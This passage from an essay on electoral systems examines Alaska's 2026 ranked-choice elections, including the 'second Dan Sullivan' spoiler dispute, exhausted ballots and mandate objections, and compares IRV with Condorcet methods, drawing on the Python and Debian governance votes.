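| Gerald Heikes | 6,107 | 2.1% |
| Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. | 4,767 | 1.7% |
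| Write-in | 886 | 0.3% |

If every vote for the teacher and for Heikes, another Republican, had gone to the senator, he would still have lost by 1,687 votes. Peltola had about 400 votes more than the minimum for a majority. Because she had a majority, she would also have won under plurality and every Smith-consistent method.

In another FairVote analysis, *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?*, Hutchinson (2026) found that 34% of the teacher's voters ranked Peltola above the senator, 23% ranked the senator above Peltola, and 43% ranked neither. If the teacher had not run and his voters had otherwise kept the same rankings, Peltola's lead would have grown by about 500 votes.

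The Justice Department's test would have worked badly in a closer race. If the senator had lost by 3,000 votes, the department would have asked the court to block certification because the teacher had received more votes than that. But on these rankings, the senator would have lost by slightly more without the teacher in the race. Comparing the margin with a suspected spoiler's vote total assumes that all of those votes were taken from one side, an assumption that can be checked with ranked ballots.

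ISDA guarantees that the check finds the same winner whenever the suspect is outside the Smith set, as the teacher was. IRV doesn't guarantee this, although that did no harm here. But any method can use only the marks on the ballot, so a voter who picked the wrong Sullivan by mistake and ranked nobody else would not have helped the senator under IRV or Ranked Pairs.

Hutchinson thinks there was little confusion. Of the teacher's voters who preferred Peltola to the senator, 73% ranked the Democrat first for governor, and 75% of those who preferred the senator ranked a Republican first. That looks more like protest voting than confusion. It is weaker evidence about the 43% who ranked neither Peltola nor the senator, who may have included more of the confused voters. But there were about 2,000 of them, and the senator lost by more than 12,500 votes.

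The size of the win did more to end the dispute than any argument about counting. The Justice Department dropped its appeal as moot. Senator Sullivan accepted the certified result but said he trusted the investigations to answer the remaining questions. Trump called for both minor candidates' votes to go to the senator, which would not have changed the outcome. Peltola had the strongest claim a winner can have under any of these methods, but she still faced an argument about how the field had been assembled. No voting method could have prevented that argument, because the accusation was about people's conduct rather than the count.

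### Which complaints a Smith-consistent winner would remove

Electing from the Smith set would have changed some of these disputes more than others.

| Complaint | Example | Under a Smith-consistent method |
|---|---|---|
| A majority preferred somebody else | Montroll, Begich in 2022 | Removed if there is a Condorcet winner |
| The winner trailed in first places | Wright's lead over Kiss | Remains, and can get stronger |
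| Exhausted ballots | Alaska's 2026 House race | Remains |
| The count is hard to follow | Both Alaska repeal campaigns | Changes, depending on whether there is a cycle |
| A planted candidate | Alaska's 2026 Senate race | Effect on the count often removed, accusation remains |

Exhausted ballots mattered most in the House race. Begich beat Bill Hill, an independent, by 51.35% to 48.65% in the final round. State Democrats had backed Hill, but the ballot also listed a Democrat, Eric Hafner, who was serving a 20-year federal prison sentence and had never lived in Alaska. Hanson (2026) pointed out in the *Newsweek* article *Forget the second Dan Sullivan. Eric Hafner was Alaska’s bigger spoiler* that Hafner had 7.3% on election night, more than four times the teacher's share.

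When IRV eliminated Hafner, 45% of his ballots ended up with Hill and 6% with Begich. The other half or so ranked neither, and they made up about 3.6% of all votes cast if Hafner's final share was close to his share on election night. Begich beat Hill by about 2.6%, so Hill would have won if roughly three-quarters of those voters had ranked him and left off Begich.

Nobody knows whether they would have wanted to. Some may have objected to Hill or not cared. Either way, a Smith-consistent method would have produced the same winner and left the same complaint. The head-to-head comparison between Begich and Hill also leaves out ballots that rank neither. It is hard to imagine either minor candidate beating Begich.

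Exhausted ballots also make majorities look bigger. In the governor's race, the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won outright with 51.0% of first choices. Huang calculated that Kreiss-Tomkins would have had 57.4% if the count had continued to a final round against the Republican Bernadette Wilson. Few supporters of the other two Republicans ranked him above Wilson, so most of the increase came from ballots that dropped out. Alaska excludes such "inactive" ballots from later rounds, according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Results* (2026). Reports of Condorcet results have the same problem, since "55% preferred X to Y" usually means 55% of those who ranked at least one of them.

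The number of exhausted ballots depends partly on how campaigns tell their supporters to vote. Republican candidates for governor told voters to rank all three of them and leave off Kreiss-Tomkins, the opposite of the advice Palin had given her supporters in 2022. Among voters whose first choice was a Republican, over 67% went on to rank somebody second, compared with only 25% of Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters. A Condorcet method would change what advice parties have reason to give.

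Pairwise counting has a practical advantage in addressing the complaint about an opaque count. Under IRV, officials need all the ballots to know whom to eliminate, because a few late votes can change the order of elimination and send thousands of other ballots to different candidates. Alaska does not run its rounds until 15 days after the election, when the last eligible absentee ballots have arrived. It publishes rounds for each precinct, but these are for information only. Adding them up does not give the statewide result, since different precincts can eliminate different candidates.

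In a four-candidate race, each precinct could publish the totals for all six head-to-head comparisons, and anybody could add them up across precincts with a calculator. Foley and Maskin argue in the Democracy Reform Primer Series that voters could then follow the comparisons on election night much as they now follow a two-candidate race. Late absentee ballots would still delay the final result.

IRV can also be more open than its critics suggest. Alaska publishes the rankings on every scanned ballot, so outsiders can repeat the count. FairVote did so for the House race, and Huang reports that its result nearly matched the official one. This helps people who can analyze a large data file or who trust someone who can.

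If there is a cycle, the advantage shifts, because officials can no longer give the simple explanation "She beat each of the others" and would have to explain why one of several defeats does not count. Cycles are rare enough that a state might go decades without one, so most voters would first hear of the rule in the middle of a dispute.

There would still be other reasons to plant candidates. Alaska's general election has four places, and it takes very few votes to get the last one. Heikes finished fifth in the Senate primary with 1,741 votes, about 1% of the total, and advanced because the fourth-place candidate withdrew. A Smith-consistent count in November would not affect who reaches the general election, so the parties would still have reason to press minor candidates to stay in or drop out before the ballots were printed.

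The practice is not limited to ranked ballots. Hutchinson cites an *Axios* report that groups aligned with the two major parties spent over $16.5 million in 2026 promoting independent and third-party candidates in more than 40 congressional races, hoping to draw votes from the other side. Most of those races used plurality, where the tactic is much more likely to work.

### Whether a compromise winner has a mandate

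A Smith-consistent method would worsen only the complaint about first places. If Alaska had elected Begich in August 2022, he would have taken office despite finishing third in first choices, about 22,000 behind Peltola. Her supporters could have said that he had no mandate because few people had wanted him.

Foley and Maskin answer this objection with an example:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
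|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Red | Purple | Blue |
| 25% | Purple | Red | Blue |
| 30% | Blue | Purple | Red |

Plurality and IRV both elect Red. Under IRV, Purple is eliminated and Red then beats Blue by 70% to 30%. But 55% of the voters prefer Purple to Red, and 70% prefer Purple to Blue. The main argument for electing Purple is that majority rule means electing the candidate whom majorities prefer to each rival. If Red takes office, most voters would rather have had Purple, whereas no majority would prefer either Red or Blue to Purple.

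Foley and Maskin also ask what would happen if Blue had no serious support. If the 30% who ranked Blue first instead voted Purple, Red, Blue, Purple would have 55% of first places and would win under any ordinary method, even though nobody had changed their mind about Purple and Red. If Purple deserves to beat Red in that election, they see no reason why Red should win just because 30% of the voters like Blue best.

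A critic can resist this step because the change does reveal something about Purple. 30% of the voters now like her best, when before they only liked her better than Red. Ranked ballots don't show whether Blue's supporters would be happy with Purple or would barely notice the difference. Foley and Maskin themselves credit Borda with taking some account of how strongly people feel, though it does so only by counting places on the ballot.

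Another weakness in Purple's mandate is that no single majority preferred her to both rivals. The 55% who prefer her to Red are her own supporters and Blue's, and the 70% who prefer her to Blue are her own supporters and Red's. Only her own 25% belong to both majorities, so she has no mandate if a mandate means a body of voters large enough to govern with.

Red doesn't have one either. Red's 45% is a minority, and the 70% in IRV's final round includes Purple's supporters, who chose Red only after IRV had eliminated their favorite. The objection about first places therefore weakens the claim that the people wanted Purple, but it doesn't show that anyone else had a better claim. A majority prefers Purple to any candidate who might replace her.

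I think that conclusion about the argument is right, but it does little to solve the political problem of getting voters to accept the winner. Newspapers report first choices, and "Third-place candidate wins" is a simple headline. Defending the result requires explaining two head-to-head comparisons and the idea that a second choice counts fully against a candidate ranked lower. The defense is weaker still when some voters don't rank every candidate. More voters preferred Begich to Peltola than the reverse, but they were under half of all voters.

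Foley and Maskin's proposed ballot would partly get around this. Voters would only choose between pairs of candidates, so no official count could show that the winner had lost on first choices. Foley and Maskin think Americans are fixated on first choices partly because they are used to plurality voting. But pollsters would still ask people for their favorite, and a losing campaign could quote the polls.

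### What people say in surveys

Surveys about ranked ballots often ask whether people can use them, which doesn't show whether they accept the winner. Huang cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of Alaska's voters called ranked-choice voting simple. That same year, just under half of those who voted on repealing the system supported repeal. Many people evidently found the ballot easy but still disliked something about the system.

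Huang also cites polling by Alaskans for Better Elections, a group that supports the system, in which voters who ranked only one candidate said they did so because they liked only that one. If that is true of most of them, exhausted ballots result more often from choice than from misunderstanding. The polling does not show whether those voters accepted a winner they had not ranked.

None of these figures comes from a Smith-consistent election. Foley and Maskin list public acceptance of Condorcet voting as an open research question. They do not know whether voters who learned about the method would support it, how much the rule for resolving cycles would affect their view, or whether they would prefer a ranked ballot to a series of pairwise choices.

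An experiment on the mandate objection would have to separate the effect of who won from the effect of how the win is explained. Researchers could show all participants the same centrist winner, give some only the first-place totals and others only the head-to-head results, and then ask whether the winner deserved the office. The answers of people whose candidate lost would matter most, because the winner's supporters would usually accept the result anyway.

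### Organizations that count head to head

In 2018, the core developers of the programming language Python needed a new governance system after its creator, Guido van Rossum, gave up his role as final decision-maker. The draft rules for choosing among the proposals used IRV. Several developers objected that IRV was a poor method, and the organizers reconsidered which method to use.

In one poll, Python developers were asked whether they would be comfortable filling in the ballot for each counting method and whether they would regard the result as legitimate. The early leader was a method that would elect the Condorcet winner or, if there was none, let the board of the Python Software Foundation decide. Its supporters liked that it avoided a complicated rule for a case that would probably never arise.

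The problem remained after the rule was left out. One developer would rather have trusted van Rossum than the board to break a tie, objecting that the board did not follow the developers' discussions and had no particular competence for the task. The discussion also included a defense of IRV on the grounds of later-no-harm, and an objection to the poll itself. A group that disagrees about voting methods has no neutral method for settling the disagreement, and this poll, which opponents of IRV seemed to be running, used approval voting, in which people tick every option they accept.

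The developers eventually used a Condorcet count, which produced a Condorcet winner, and adopted the steering council that still runs the project. Most of them had apparently been willing to accept any of the main proposals, which probably helped as much as the voting method did.

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, has much longer experience, having adopted a version of Beat Path in 2003 for its yearly leader elections and policy votes. Its ballots include a default option, such as "none of the above". Before looking for a winner, Debian removes any option that fails to beat the default.

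This safeguard can let burying succeed where it would fail under ordinary Beat Path. Suppose 49 voters rank X, Y, None; 45 rank Y, X, None; and six rank None, X, Y. X beats both and wins. If Y's 45 supporters vote Y, None, X instead, None beats X 51 to 49. Debian's rules then eliminate X, and Y wins. Ordinary Beat Path would discard None's narrow majority over X as the weakest in the cycle and still elect X. The extra rule makes sense for an organization that wants to be able to reject every proposal, but the example shows that a method's resistance to strategy can depend on details the usual criteria don't cover.

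Debian's most bitter dispute of this period came in 2014, when its eight-member technical committee split four to four over which program should start up the system. The vote did not involve a cycle, and the chair used his casting vote to choose systemd. Some opponents never accepted the decision and started a separate version of Debian, Devuan. They objected mainly to the software, so a better method of counting the votes would hardly have won them over.

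Experience of this kind shows that people can rank options, publish pairwise results and accept them for years. It is much weaker evidence about a Senate race. Members of a software project know the subject well and often know one another, and they have no advertising campaigns or daily polls to help them organize a burial. They can also copy the software and leave if they lose, whereas a losing party in Alaska has to wait for the next election, go to court or try to change the rules.
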